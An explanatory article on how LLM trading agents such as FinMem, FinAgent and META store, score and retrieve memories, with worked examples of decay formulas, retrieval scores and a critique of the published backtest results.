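# Layered memory and reflection in LLM trading agents: what they retrieve and how they fail

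## How an LLM trading agent decides, and why it is given a memory

An LLM trading agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads market information and chooses trades. The model only turns text into text, so ordinary software gathers news and prices, puts them in a prompt (the text the model receives), reads the answer and sends an order. Many of these agents also have a memory, which is a store of news summaries, company reports and past decisions. The software picks a few items from it before each trade. In some designs, the model also writes short lessons about what moved prices, and the software saves them in the same store.

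Researchers began publishing such agents in 2023. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field up to September 2026 and found 80 systems that choose trades and that their builders had tested in a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Ordinary investors now also use agents to trade with real money. In late September 2026 the US broker Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers can cap the size of trades or insist on approving each one. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves, and eToro, Public and Coinbase allow similar connections.

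### One trading day

The FinMem agent trades one stock at a time. *FINMEM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the sample question "Can you make an investment decision on TSLA on 1/24/2023?" (TSLA is Tesla's stock ticker). Along with the question, the software sends the LLM a description of a trader that covers background on the industry, the stock's past performance, and an attitude to risk that can switch between bold and cautious depending on recent results.

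Next, the model condenses the day's news into a short paragraph that keeps the facts and mood relevant to Tesla shares, and the software saves the paragraph in memory as one entry. The same happens to company reports, which arrive far less often. US public companies file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. A Form 10-Q, with unaudited accounts, follows each of the first three quarters of the financial year, and a Form 10-K, filed once a year, contains audited accounts and a fuller description of the business and its risks. FinMem keeps news, quarterly reports and annual reports in separate layers, each with its own rate of forgetting.

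The software calculates the stock's return over the last few trading days and writes it directly into the prompt. It also gives every memory entry a retrieval score, which combines the entry's age, its closeness to the question and its assigned weight, and copies the five highest-scoring entries from each layer into the prompt. Researchers call this top-K selection. With K set to 5 and three layers, the model receives fifteen entries, however many the store contains.

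The model gives a "Buy", "Sell" or "Hold" decision for a single share, a written reason, and the ID numbers of the memory entries it lists as most influential. The entries that actually influenced the decision may be different.

The software then updates the memory. If it identifies a cited entry as pivotal to a profitable trade, it raises that entry's weight, which makes the entry more likely to be retrieved again. The model also rereads its decisions, reasons and returns from the past several days and writes a summary, which the software stores in the layer where entries fade most slowly. A reflection is a step like this, in which the model writes a conclusion about past information, price moves or trades and the software stores it.

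This is how FinMem works when it makes its own decisions. Before that, it goes through a training phase on a little over a year of older data, in which the prompt includes the next day's price change and the model only has to explain it.

### Measuring the results

Yu and colleagues backtested FinMem, meaning they simulated its trading on past market data and recorded what it would have earned. A backtest means little if the agent has information from after the simulated day. This error, called look-ahead bias, is hard to rule out with a language model because its training data may cover that day. Trading costs also matter, since an agent that trades daily pays them daily. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 papers in *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* and noted that few considered these costs. Two years later, Xia and colleagues found that 47 of the 80 systems they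 examined treated costs explicitly.

Even the word "return" needs some care. Ding and colleagues define cumulative return as the change in an investment's value divided by its starting value. Yu and colleagues instead take the logarithm of each day's price ratio, multiply it by the agent's action for the day, and add up the results:

$$\text{cumulative return} = \sum_t \ln\left(\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}\right)\cdot \text{action}_t$$

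Here $p_t$ is the closing price on day $t$. Presumably "Buy" counts as 1, "Sell" as −1 and "Hold" as 0. A sell decision would then earn money when the price falls, and "Hold" would mean having no position, whereas someone who already owns the stock would take it to mean keeping the shares. One of the older models that Yu and colleagues tried answered "Hold" for long stretches, and the daily volatility of its returns was 0.23%, compared with 3.8% for Tesla, which fits this reading.

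The confusion matters because the usual benchmark for a single stock is buy and hold, which means buying the stock on the first day and keeping it throughout. In a test from mid-June to late December 2022, buying and holding Tesla scored −66.9% on the summed measure, which corresponds to losing about 49% of the money. An agent that answered "Hold" every day would have scored zero, beating the benchmark by 67 points without using any news. Beating buy and hold on a falling stock is therefore weak evidence of skill.

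A common benchmark for agents that choose among several assets is the 1/N portfolio, which splits the money equally among N assets. With $10,000 and five stocks, it puts $2,000 in each. This requires no forecast, so an agent that cannot beat it has added no value by choosing among the assets.

Two other measures account for risk. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe deposit would pay), divided by the volatility of returns (their standard deviation). Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in value from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. Suppose an account earns 4%, −2%, 4% and −2% over four months, while a safe deposit pays 0.25% a month. The average return is 1%, the excess over the deposit is 0.75% and the standard deviation is 3%, so the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives the more familiar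 yearly figure of about 0.87. The account never falls more than 2% below a peak, so its maximum drawdown is 2%.

If the two good months come before the two bad ones, the account still ends at $103.88 and the Sharpe ratio is the same. But the value climbs to $108.16 before it drops, so the maximum drawdown is now almost 4%. The Sharpe ratio ignores the order of gains and losses, which usually matters to an investor who has to sit through the losses.

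### The prompt, the store and the weights

A language model already seems to know a great deal, so the reason for giving an agent a memory still needs explaining. Part of the difficulty is that "what the agent knows" can mean three things. The first is the text in the prompt, which the model uses for a single decision and does not retain. The second is the external store, a database that lasts as long as the software keeps it and in which a person can read, correct or delete any line. The third is what the model absorbed from its training text, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

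Suppose Tesla cuts its car prices. That day, the news is in the prompt. A month later it is in the store, and the model sees it only if it scores among the top entries. A model whose training text covers the period may also associate Tesla with price cuts through its weights. Xia and colleagues point out that such knowledge is hard to trace to a source and usually takes further training to update, so old market patterns can persist in a model's answers after the market has changed. They also argue for keeping account balances, positions and open orders out of all three kinds of memory. Those belong in a separate record that the model can read but not change, because a mistake about how many shares the agent owns is worse than an outdated headline.

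Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole cycle as two equations, here slightly simplified:

$$a_t = \pi\big(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t),\, g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The model $\pi$ produces an action $a_t$ from today's input $x_t$, the entries that $R$ reads from the memory $M_t$, and the goals $g_t$. The update $U$ then makes tomorrow's memory from today's memory, the input, the action, what happened next ($o_t$) and any reward ($r_t$). In most trading agents $\pi$ does not change from day to day, so whatever the agent learns from a trade, rightly or wrongly, has to pass through $M$. Du warns that one bad write can affect decisions many steps later.

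### Finding an entry by its meaning

The software picks entries relevant to a question by comparing meanings, because matching words would miss a story about "weak deliveries" when the question concerns falling sales. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If each list is pictured as an arrow, cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and an entry at (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while an entry at (4, −3) scores 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

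FinMem uses an OpenAI embedding model for this and the FAISS search library to find the closest entries quickly. According to Du, such a store can show which record is most similar but not what caused what, and the most similar record may not be the most useful. The search also has little to match against when a query contains little more than a stock's name and a date, though FinMem adds the description of the trader to the query.

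### Where the design came from

Scored memory of this kind started outside finance. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues built a small simulated town whose 25 characters were controlled by a language model. A character's full history did not fit in the prompt, and they expected that it would distract the model even if it did. When they asked Isabella, who runs a café, what she was passionate about, the model gave a bland reply about collaborations and cleanliness if it worked from a summary of her whole history, but a specific one about making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party if it worked from a handful of retrieved memories.

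The retrieval score in *Generative Agents* (2023) added up recency, importance and relevance. Recency decayed with each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. For importance, the model rated each memory from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. The characters also wrote reflections, general conclusions drawn from their recent memories, and stored them with their other memories. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) credits this work with the principle that an agent manages its own memory, which now also shapes the notes files that coding agents keep.

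Prompts have since grown much longer, and some models accept more than a million tokens (word fragments). Xia and colleagues argue that selection is still necessary because models reason worse when the relevant passage sits in the middle of a very long prompt. Du cites a test built on chains of tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. Replacing an agent that managed its memory with one that relied on a long prompt alone cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%. The earlier facts in those tasks remain true and useful, but a trader has much less assurance that last month's explanation still applies.

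*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns without any change to the model's weights. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short critique of what went wrong. The critique goes into the prompt for the next try, with at most three kept at a time. The agent eventually completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. On a set of questions that required reasoning over documents, written critiques improved accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model its previous attempt, which suggests that the critiques themselves helped.

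Trading agents adopted this idea under quite different conditions. Reflexion's agent retries the same task and gets a fairly reliable signal of success or failure, whereas a trading day never repeats and a sensible purchase can lose money because of an unforeseeable announcement. A critique of that purchase may teach the model to avoid something that was not a mistake.

The first layered memory for trading appeared in *TradingGPT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from a group at the Stevens Institute of Technology. It reused the memory score from *Generative Agents* and divided the memory into a short-term layer for daily investment messages, a middle-term layer for quarterly strategies and a long-term layer for broad market indicators. The group planned several agents with different attitudes to risk, which would debate their trades. The paper contains a design, sample prompts and a plan for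 experiments, but no trading results. Later that year, the same group published FinMem, which used a single agent and was backtested on five stocks. Later systems built on this pattern; FinAgent, for example, added price charts to the news and figures.

Yu and colleagues criticized the original design for ranking everything in one stream. That works tolerably for a villager, whose memories of breakfast and a conversation in the park fade at much the same speed, but a trader's sources go out of date at different speeds. A headline can lose most of its value within days, while an annual report may stay informative until the next one appears, so a single rate of forgetting will either keep the headline too long or drop the report too soon.

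## Memory layers, forgetting and the retrieval score

Yu and colleagues replace the single stream with three layers: shallow for news, intermediate for 10-Q reports and deep for 10-K reports. The deep layer also receives the model's reviews of its own recent trading, which they call extended reflections. An entry belongs to one layer at a time. The software picks the top K entries from each layer separately, so a day with forty headlines cannot push a quarterly report out of the prompt.

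The layers are modeled on theories of human memory, and entries fade along a curve based on the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who studied how quickly people forget. His research may suggest a shape for the curve, but it cannot establish how many weeks a delivery figure matters to Tesla's share price. Xia and colleagues treat such psychological terms as background and classify agents' memories by how they store and retrieve information. FinMem's rates of forgetting are likewise best read as settings that its designers chose.

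### The three parts of the score

An entry's retrieval score is a plain sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{relevance} + \text{importance}$$

Recency depends on the entry's age in days, $\delta$, and on a constant $Q$ that Yu and colleagues call stability:

$$\text{recency} = e^{-\delta/Q}$$

A new entry has a recency of 1, which falls to 0.37 after $Q$ days, where $Q$ is the stability of the entry's layer. $Q$ is 14 days in the shallow layer, 90 days (about a quarter) in the intermediate layer and 365 days in the deep layer. After two weeks, a news item in the shallow layer has a recency of 0.37, while an annual report in the deep layer still has 0.96.

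Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the entry, $m_E$, and the embedding of the query, $m_P$:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{m_E \cdot m_P}{\lVert m_E\rVert\,\lVert m_P\rVert}$$

The query changes little from day to day, so an entry's relevance probably stays about the same while it remains in the store, and its rank changes mainly because it ages and newer entries arrive.

Importance is a starting value $v$ that shrinks by a fixed percentage each day:

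$$\text{importance} = v \cdot \alpha^{\delta}$$

The software draws $v$ at random from 40, 60 and 80, with probabilities that depend on the layer. The base $\alpha$ also depends on the layer, and Yu and colleagues set it by experiment.

| Layer | Contents | Stability $Q$ | Base $\alpha$ | Chance of starting at 40 / 60 / 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | News summaries | 14 days | 0.9 | 80% / 15% / 5% |
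| Intermediate | 10-Q summaries | 90 days | 0.967 | 5% / 80% / 15% |
| Deep | 10-K summaries, extended reflections | 365 days | 0.988 | 5% / 15% / 80% |

Importance scores can be in the tens while recency cannot exceed 1, so importance would dominate if the scores were added directly. Yu and colleagues scale any component above 1 to the range from 0 to 1 before adding, but they do not give the scaling rule. The calculations here assume the software divides importance by 100, so 80 becomes 0.8.

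### Ranking two news items

Suppose the shallow layer contains two items about Tesla. One is two days old, with a starting value of 40 and a similarity of 0.75 to the query. The other is ten days old, with a starting value of 80 and a similarity of 0.85.

| | Two days old | Ten days old |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | $e^{-2/14}$ = 0.87 | $e^{-10/14}$ = 0.49 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Importance | 40 × 0.9² = 32.4, scaled to 0.32 | 80 × 0.9¹⁰ = 27.9, scaled to 0.28 |
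| Score | 1.94 | 1.62 |

The newer item wins comfortably. The older item started with higher importance, but that importance has since decayed below the newer item's, so any scaling rule that preserves the order of importance gives the same winner. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, the older item would have scored only 1.77.

This happens because age lowers both recency and importance, which in the shallow layer halves about every six and a half days. At least for news, the score therefore mostly measures freshness, although it looks like an even mix of three considerations. That may be what a trader wants from headlines, but an old item that fits today's question unusually well has little chance of being retrieved.

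Later designers have weighted the parts differently. *LiveMACE* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents in changing markets, includes a memory with this score, where $d$ is the age in days:

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \cdot \text{similarity} + 0.2 \cdot 0.5^{\,d/7}$$

LiveMACE's retrieval score has no importance term, and age can lower an entry's score by at most 0.2 points, which a similarity advantage of 0.25 offsets. Of the same two items, the newer scores 0.764 and the older 0.754, but the older one would rank first if its similarity were 0.87 instead of 0.85. The two stores hold different contents, which may justify part of the difference. LiveMACE's memory is meant for reusable trading experience and excludes event logs, and a general lesson should go out of date more slowly than a headline.

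### When the software deletes an entry

FinMem's software deletes an entry when its recency drops below 0.05 or its unscaled importance drops below 5. Recency reaches 0.05 after $Q \cdot \ln 20$ days, and importance reaches 5 after $\ln(v/5) / (-\ln \alpha)$ days. The table gives these times for an entry that never earns a bonus.

| Layer | Importance limit, start 40 | Start 60 | Start 80 | Recency limit |
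|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 20 days | 24 days | 26 days | 42 days |
| Intermediate | 62 days | 74 days | 83 days | 270 days |
| Deep | 172 days | 206 days | 230 days | 1,093 days |

An ordinary entry always reaches the importance limit first, so the recency limit never removes it. A news item lasts about three or four weeks, which seems reasonable or even generous. The numbers are wrong for the deep layer. An annual report lasts between 172 and 230 days, but the next one appears after roughly 365, so the layer built for annual reports contains no current one for at least four and a half months of every year, and for more than six after an unlucky draw.

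Quarterly reports have a similar gap. They stay in memory for 62 to 83 days but arrive about 91 days apart, or closer to six months apart around the end of the financial year, when there is no 10-Q.

Yu and colleagues, however, write that importance falls to the threshold of 5 after 30, 90 and 365 days in the three layers, which does not match their constants. The journal version, which *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* accepted in July 2025, repeats both the constants and this statement, so the mismatch is unlikely to be a slip in an early draft. No entry starts at 100, but one that did would last 28 days in the shallow layer and 89 in the intermediate one, close to the first two figures, and only 248 days in the deep layer.

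Another possible explanation is that the software counts trading days, of which there are about 252 in a year. In calendar time, news would then last 29 to 38 days, quarterly reports 90 to 120 and annual reports 250 to 333. The first two claims would hold, but an annual report would still expire before the next one arrived. This explanation also fits poorly with the stability constants, which Yu and colleagues explain as two weeks, a quarter and a year in days. The program that ran their experiments may use different numbers from the printed ones. Raising the base slightly, from 0.988 to about 0.9925, would let a report that started at 80 last a full year.

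FinMem's main test on Tesla ran from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. Yu and colleagues note that Tesla published a Form 10-K between 17 August 2021 and 10 February 2022. Counting calendar days, even the most favourable draw would have kept the filing's summary in memory only until 28 September 2022, eight days before the test began, unless bonuses or a promotion extended its life. Yu and colleagues had chosen the training period partly so that its entries would still influence the agent during the test.

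An annual report may drop out of the prompt long before the software deletes it. The deep layer gains a new extended reflection every day, and if the software stores each as a separate entry, the report soon competes with dozens of them. If a report starts with an importance of 80, its recency and scaled importance add up to 1.48 after 30 days. Reflections from the past week or so that also started at 80 score about 1.7 or more on the same two parts. To get back into the top five, the report needs a similarity roughly 0.2 higher than theirs, which is hard to achieve when both the reflections and the query are about trading Tesla. The deep layer, which should preserve slow-moving facts about the company, would then mostly supply the model with its own recent opinions.

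### Bonuses and promotion

Two rules can extend an entry's life. One adds 5 points to the entry's importance when the software identifies it as pivotal to a successful trade, though the entry may not deserve the credit. The bonus lasts much longer in the deep layer. A news item that starts at 40 loses 4 points on its first day, so the bonus offsets little more than a day of fading. An annual report that starts at 80 loses about 1 point, so the bonus offsets about five days. Even so, the report would need at least three bonuses to last a year, and three would be enough only if each arrived just before deletion.

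Frequent bonuses can also inflate importance scores. If an entry earned a bonus every day, its importance would approach 50 points in the shallow layer and 417 in the deep layer, the levels at which daily losses cancel the gains. Yu and colleagues mention no cap. If the software divides by the highest importance in the layer, a few such entries would shrink the differences among all the others.

The other rule is promotion. A counter tracks how often the model cites an entry as influential, and once the entry meets the criteria, the software moves it to a deeper layer and resets its recency to 1. Yu and colleagues do not specify the criteria, so readers cannot tell how many citations promotion takes. Entries last much longer in deeper layers. A news item with 30 points of importance left would last another 17 days in the shallow layer and about 148 in the deep one.

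*InvestorBench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a set of trading tests that reuses FinMem's memory, prints part of the store for a decision on Tesla on 25 October 2022. The deep layer contains a reflection and a news item about "whale trades", reporting that a large investor had made bearish bets through Tesla options. Promotion presumably moved the news item there, since news starts in the shallow layer. Such news is among the most short-lived market information, but it now fades at the rate designed for annual reports.

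### A starting value drawn by lot

FinMem's random draw is an odd design choice because it ignores an entry's content and uses only its layer. In *Generative Agents*, the model read each memory and rated its importance. In FinMem, a bankruptcy warning and a list of analysts' favourite car stocks in the same layer have the same 5% chance of starting with an importance score of 80.

Li and colleagues also print a memory store from 5 March 2021, when Tesla's share price was falling sharply. The short-term layer contained a report that Tesla's registrations in Germany had risen 78% in a year, and another that its US market share was slipping to Ford's electric Mustang. It also contained an item about someone burning a Banksy artwork and selling it as a digital token, which the model had labelled positive for investors. The starting values could not separate these three items. The similarity term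 should lower the Banksy item's score, but its summary had been written for a Tesla investor, which probably brings its embedding closer to the query.

Under the formulas, when two news items are stored on the same day, drawing 80 instead of 40 initially adds 0.4 points, as much as an item's recency score loses in a week. An item that starts at 80 can score as high as fresh, equally relevant items that start at 40 for about three days. The two draws are the same in two thirds of pairs and so don't affect the ranking, but in the remaining third, the less useful item is as likely as the more useful one to get the higher draw.

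A fixed starting value for each layer would keep the advantages of the random draw without the noise. The draw spares the model from rating every headline, and there is little reason to think a model can tell on the day which headline will matter. The average starting value also rises from 45 in the shallow layer to 75 in the deep one, which reflects the sensible idea that annual reports usually matter more than headlines. The bonuses should sort good entries from bad ones over time, but the model can cite an entry only if it reaches the prompt, so an unlucky draw also reduces the entry's chance of ever earning a bonus.

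### Forgetting by the calendar

The software also fades entries at the same rate whether or not they are still true. In the store for 25 October 2022, one entry in the shallow layer was headed "Tesla Q3 Earnings Are Imminent". Another entry, in the intermediate layer, reported that Tesla had published those results on the evening of Wednesday 19 October, and a third gave the revenue and profit figures. The first entry was therefore out of date within hours of publication, but six days later its recency was still 0.65.

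The model's written reason for buying still listed the "imminent Q3 earnings" as an encouraging sign, although it had also been given the published results. The share price rose by $2.22 the next day. Because the trade succeeded and the model had named the outdated entry among its influences, that entry was a candidate for a bonus under FinMem's rules.

No choice of $Q$ would have fixed this. A stability of one day would have removed the headline, but also every other headline from that week, including those that were still accurate. The opposite error occurs with the annual report, whose description of Tesla's factories or debts may stay accurate for months after the software deletes it. A design that linked each forecast to the event it anticipates could delete the forecast when the event happens, but the software would have to identify that the two entries concern the same thing, and a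 similarity score does not show which entry supersedes the other.

More recent systems still rely on fixed rates. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, includes a memory in which recent records of events, actions and outcomes lose 5% of their recency per decision round, while general patterns lose 2%, giving half-lives of about 13.5 and 34 rounds. In FinMem, an entry's first layer depends on the type of document it came from. The CLQT software instead starts with individual records and, every 12 rounds, merges those that share an asset, an event and an outcome into a general pattern, which then fades more slowly. Slow forgetting therefore depends on repetition, which is better evidence that something will last than its appearance in a 10-K. The retrieval score also rises with overlap in market regime, a period in which prices behave in a broadly consistent way, such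 as a rising or falling market.

The CLQT paper reports that its memory's rates were not tuned against returns. This is sensible, because rates chosen for their profits on past data may fit only that period. Yu and colleagues write that they arrived at FinMem's importance bases "through experimentation" but do not describe the experiments.

### The same memory for other assets

Li and colleagues extended FinMem's design from stocks to cryptocurrencies and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like stocks and usually track a market index). They kept the three layers and every constant, and they too state that entries in the deep layer reach the threshold after 365 days.

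The constants suit the new markets less well. Bitcoin has no quarterly or annual reports, and the cryptocurrency data consist of prices, news and a sentiment label for each story, so presumably only promoted news and reflections can fill the two deeper layers. Even for stocks, the training phase ran only from July to September 2020, when a company whose financial year ends in December publishes no annual report.

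Li and colleagues argue that layers with separate rates work better than retrieval by similarity alone, which is how they describe FinAgent's memory. Their experiments do not test this, because they gave the same memory to all 13 language models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview. The store from March 2021 offers some indirect evidence of how much depends on the model that reads the memories. Most of its entries were neutral or positive while the price fell. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 and o1-preview could still reach a consistent "Sell" by drawing on price momentum and their own reflections, but two large open models changed their answers from run to run.

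### How many entries to retrieve

After ranking the memories in a layer, the software retrieves only the top K. Xia and colleagues consider the choice of K one of the core problems of memory design, because a longer list is more likely to include the relevant memories but also fills the prompt with irrelevant ones. Yu and colleagues tested four values of K, chosen to put the total number of retrieved memories below, near and above the five to nine items that people can keep in mind at once, according to a classic finding in psychology.

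The test used only Tesla stock. The agent trained on data from 14 March to 15 June 2022 and traded from 16 June to 28 December, using the attitude to risk that changes with recent returns. Yu and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting.

| K | Entries in the prompt (at most) | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.1% | 1.86 | 25.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 29.4% | 1.12 | 27.1% |
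| 5 | 15 | 54.7% | 2.50 | 12.6% |
| 10 | 30 | 79.4% | 2.75 | 17.1% |
| Buy and hold | – | −66.9% | −2.08 | 67.3% |

K = 10 gave the highest return and Sharpe ratio, but Yu and colleagues call K = 5 the best setting for Tesla. They prefer it because it had the lowest volatility and the smallest drawdown, and because the agent with K = 10 lost a significant amount in the first part of the test, while the price was fairly stable and rising slightly. That agent made its money when the price fell after mid-October 2022.

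They suspect that the longer list mixed trivial entries with critical ones and made the model's decisions less precise, especially in a neutral market, where the news points in several directions. In a falling market, most entries would point the same way, so a few useless ones would do less harm. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because they did not examine which entries the longer prompts added or rerun the test without them.

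A bias towards selling could also explain this pattern, and more simply. An agent with that bias loses money while a stock drifts up and earns a lot when it collapses, whatever it remembers. If "Sell" counts as −1 in the summed measure, an agent that answered "Sell" every day of this test would have earned 66.9%, because buy and hold lost that much. FinMem earned less than this with K at 1, 3 or 5, and 12.5 points more with K = 10.

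Memory size also doesn't easily explain the order of the results. Going from three entries to nine cut the return by 23 points, and going from nine to fifteen raised it by 25. Yu and colleagues offer no reason why K = 3 did worst, although its nine entries are the closest match to the human limit that inspired the test. They report averages without the spread between runs, which could be wide because the model's answers vary and the software draws new starting values each time. The test also covers only one stock over six and a half months, and most of that stock's loss came in a single slide, so the results can't show whether the differences between settings are real.

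It is also unclear how much of the longer list came from the deeper layers. No annual report appeared between March and December 2022, and if the software stores each quarterly report as a single entry, the published formulas keep at most one quarterly report in memory at a time. Raising K from 5 to 10 would then add mostly news and the agent's own reflections. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the best K may depend on the volume and quality of incoming information, and Tesla, with its heavy news coverage, is far from typical in this respect.

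## Similarity: retrieving past cases that resemble today's

Relevance makes up a third of FinMem's retrieval score, but it does little to find earlier days like today because the query hardly changes from one trade to the next. Other systems build the query from the day's own news or prices. They compare this description of today with those of earlier days and put the closest matches in the prompt, where the model can use them to judge what may come next.

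Resemblance can mean different things, though. Two entries have similar wording when they cover the same subject in much the same terms, and embeddings measure this. Two days have similar market conditions when prices and trading volumes behaved alike, whatever the news. An entry is useful for the next decision when the model decides better with it in the prompt.

Suppose Tesla announces a recall. The memory entry with the most similar wording is probably a report of its previous recall, which may have come in a week when all carmakers' shares were rising. The day with the most similar market conditions may have had no recall. The most useful entry could be a note that the shares barely react to recalls that a software update can fix. Before the trade, the system can compute similarity in wording or market conditions but not usefulness, so designers have to pick something measurable and assume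 that it stands in for usefulness.

### Searching by the news

FinAgent trades one asset at a time, using news, prices and charts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Multimodal Foundation Agent for Financial Trading* that the agent searches for similar past cases because, if an earlier product launch lifted a company's shares, a new launch might do the same.

The simplest search would use the model's summary of the day's news as the query. Zhang and colleagues rejected this because the model writes that summary to support a trading decision, so it leaves out details that would help a search and includes others that mislead it. Their alternative, which they call diversified retrieval, separates the two jobs:

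1. The model reads the day's news and prices and ignores unrelated items. It labels each remaining item by how long it should affect the price (days, weeks or months) and as positive, negative or neutral.
2. It writes a summary of up to 300 tokens for the trading decision. Separately, it writes a search query of up to 100 tokens for each of the three durations, mostly from keywords in the news.
3. The software compares each query with the stored news and takes the K closest items. With M types of query, it retrieves M × K items, so three types and a K of 5 would give fifteen.
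4. The model condenses the retrieved items into a second summary, under an instruction to pay more attention to the latest news than to the past.

The software adds today's news to the store only after the search, so the search cannot match a day with itself. Duration is the only type in the printed prompts, but Zhang and colleagues list others, such as rising or falling prices and news or company reports.

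Separate queries make sense on a day with mixed news. If Tesla faces a lawsuit and opens a factory, the embedding of a single combined query will probably fall between the two subjects and match neither very well. The labels are not fully reliable, however, because they are forecasts that the model makes on the day the news arrives. The price may have fallen the morning after an item was labeled "short-term, positive". The prompt also tells the model to avoid "neutral" where it can and to label an item long-term if the duration is unclear, so the long-term group includes items whose duration the model could not determine.

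The retrieved items may not show how the earlier case ended either. They contain the old news and that day's prices. The model has information on what the price did next only if an article mentions it or one of the agent's reflections, which the software stores separately, covers it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the retrieval on its own only once, on Apple's shares. They call the improvement in annual return and Sharpe ratio obvious, but they show it in a chart without giving the numbers. They also plotted the embeddings of the retrieved news and found that items of different types formed separate clusters, which they take as proof that the method works. The clusters suggest that the queries retrieve different material, but they can't show that this material leads to better trades.

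A more informative experiment tested a version of FinAgent that had the news module, including diversified retrieval, but no reflections or trading rules. Between June and December 2023, this version's annualized return beat buy and hold by 0.9 percentage points on Amazon and 1.9 on Tesla, but fell short by 0.3 to 5.1 points on Apple, Google, Microsoft and Ethereum. The complete agent beat buy and hold on all six. The retrieved news may have helped the other parts of the agent, but there is little sign that it helped by itself.

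### Searching by the state of the market

The META agent ignores news, describes the market in numbers, and bets on the next four to eight hours. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on Bitcoin, crude oil futures, two US stock index futures and QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index.

META starts with technical indicators, which are quantities calculated from past prices and volumes. One of these, the relative strength index, compares recent gains with recent losses:

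$$\text{RSI} = 100 - \frac{100}{1 + \text{average gain}/\text{average loss}}$$

The index is about 67 when gains have been twice as large as losses. Traders often treat a reading above 70 as a sign that a price has risen too fast. Several agents each study a chart of one indicator and write a short report.

The software also turns the market's recent behaviour into a list of numbers, including indicator readings and the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the volume of each recent four-hour period, rescaled so that different price levels are comparable. It stores each past trade with its list, the action, the profit or loss, and a brief reflection. It then computes the cosine similarity between today's list and every stored one, discards anything below 0.7 and keeps at most five cases. (The published formula compares only the prices and volumes, while other passages describe a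 comparison that includes the indicators.) A final model reads the reports and the retrieved cases, and its prompt requires it to bet on a rise or a fall rather than stay out of the market.

Xu and colleagues compared this search with one that matched the text of the agents' reports. The text search barely distinguished one day from another. Its similarity scores averaged 0.90 or 0.91 on every asset, with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so a cutoff of 0.7 would exclude almost nothing. Scores from the numerical search averaged between 0.64 and 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.055. The text scores are understandably close together, since the same agents describe the same indicators in the same vocabulary every time. FinMem may well have the same problem, because one model writes all its summaries for one kind of investor in one stock.

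Accuracy here is the share of the next three four-hour periods that close on the side the agent bet on. The table combines two of Xu and colleagues' experiments.

| Asset | No memory | Search by text | Search by numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 52.5% | 50% | 52% |
| S&P 500 futures | 50% | 56% | 64% |
| Nasdaq-100 futures | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| QQQ | 55% | 50% | 61% |
| Bitcoin | 48% | 50% | 56% |

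Searching by numbers did better than searching by text on all five assets, and it took about 0.006 seconds instead of 3. Text search did worse than no memory on crude oil and QQQ, which suggests that poorly matched cases can hurt performance.

The size of the gains is hard to trust. An agent that bets at random should be right about half the time, yet Xu and colleagues' random baseline scored between 39.7% and 49%. If chance or some feature of the scoring can move a trader without skill by ten points, a gain of two to six points means little. The 22-point gain on Nasdaq-100 futures is measured against a version without memory that scored 40%, while QuantAgent, an older system that also lacks long-term memory, scored 53.3%. META with its usual memory scored 56% on crude oil in one experiment and 52% in another. None of the backtests includes trading costs, although the agent can trade every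 four hours.

Xu and colleagues also report that accuracy rose as the store grew beyond 300 trades. But the store was largest at the end of the test, so easier markets in the later months could also explain the rise.

One printed example shows what the model receives. The price was below its moving averages and the charts looked bearish. The software retrieved five past trades, four of which had bet on a fall, with similarities between 0.82 and 0.89. Two of those four had won and two had lost, so together they gave no indication of which way to bet, even though they all closely resembled the present. The model noted the mixed record, bet on a fall with medium confidence and made a profit.

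The software then added the new winning trade to its memory and deleted one of the two losing ones for repeated underperformance in similar contexts. The true record of these bets was now three wins and two losses, but the memory held three wins and one loss. Enough such deletions would make any familiar-looking situation seem more profitable than it had been.

### The same headline in two markets

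In a calm period, the headline "Central bank raises interest rates by a quarter point" might lift a regional bank's shares, because the bank's profits grow when it charges more for loans while paying depositors little extra. A year later, depositors might be moving their money to accounts that pay better, and the bonds the bank bought when rates were low might have lost value. The same headline could then make investors doubt whether the bank can survive, and its shares would fall.

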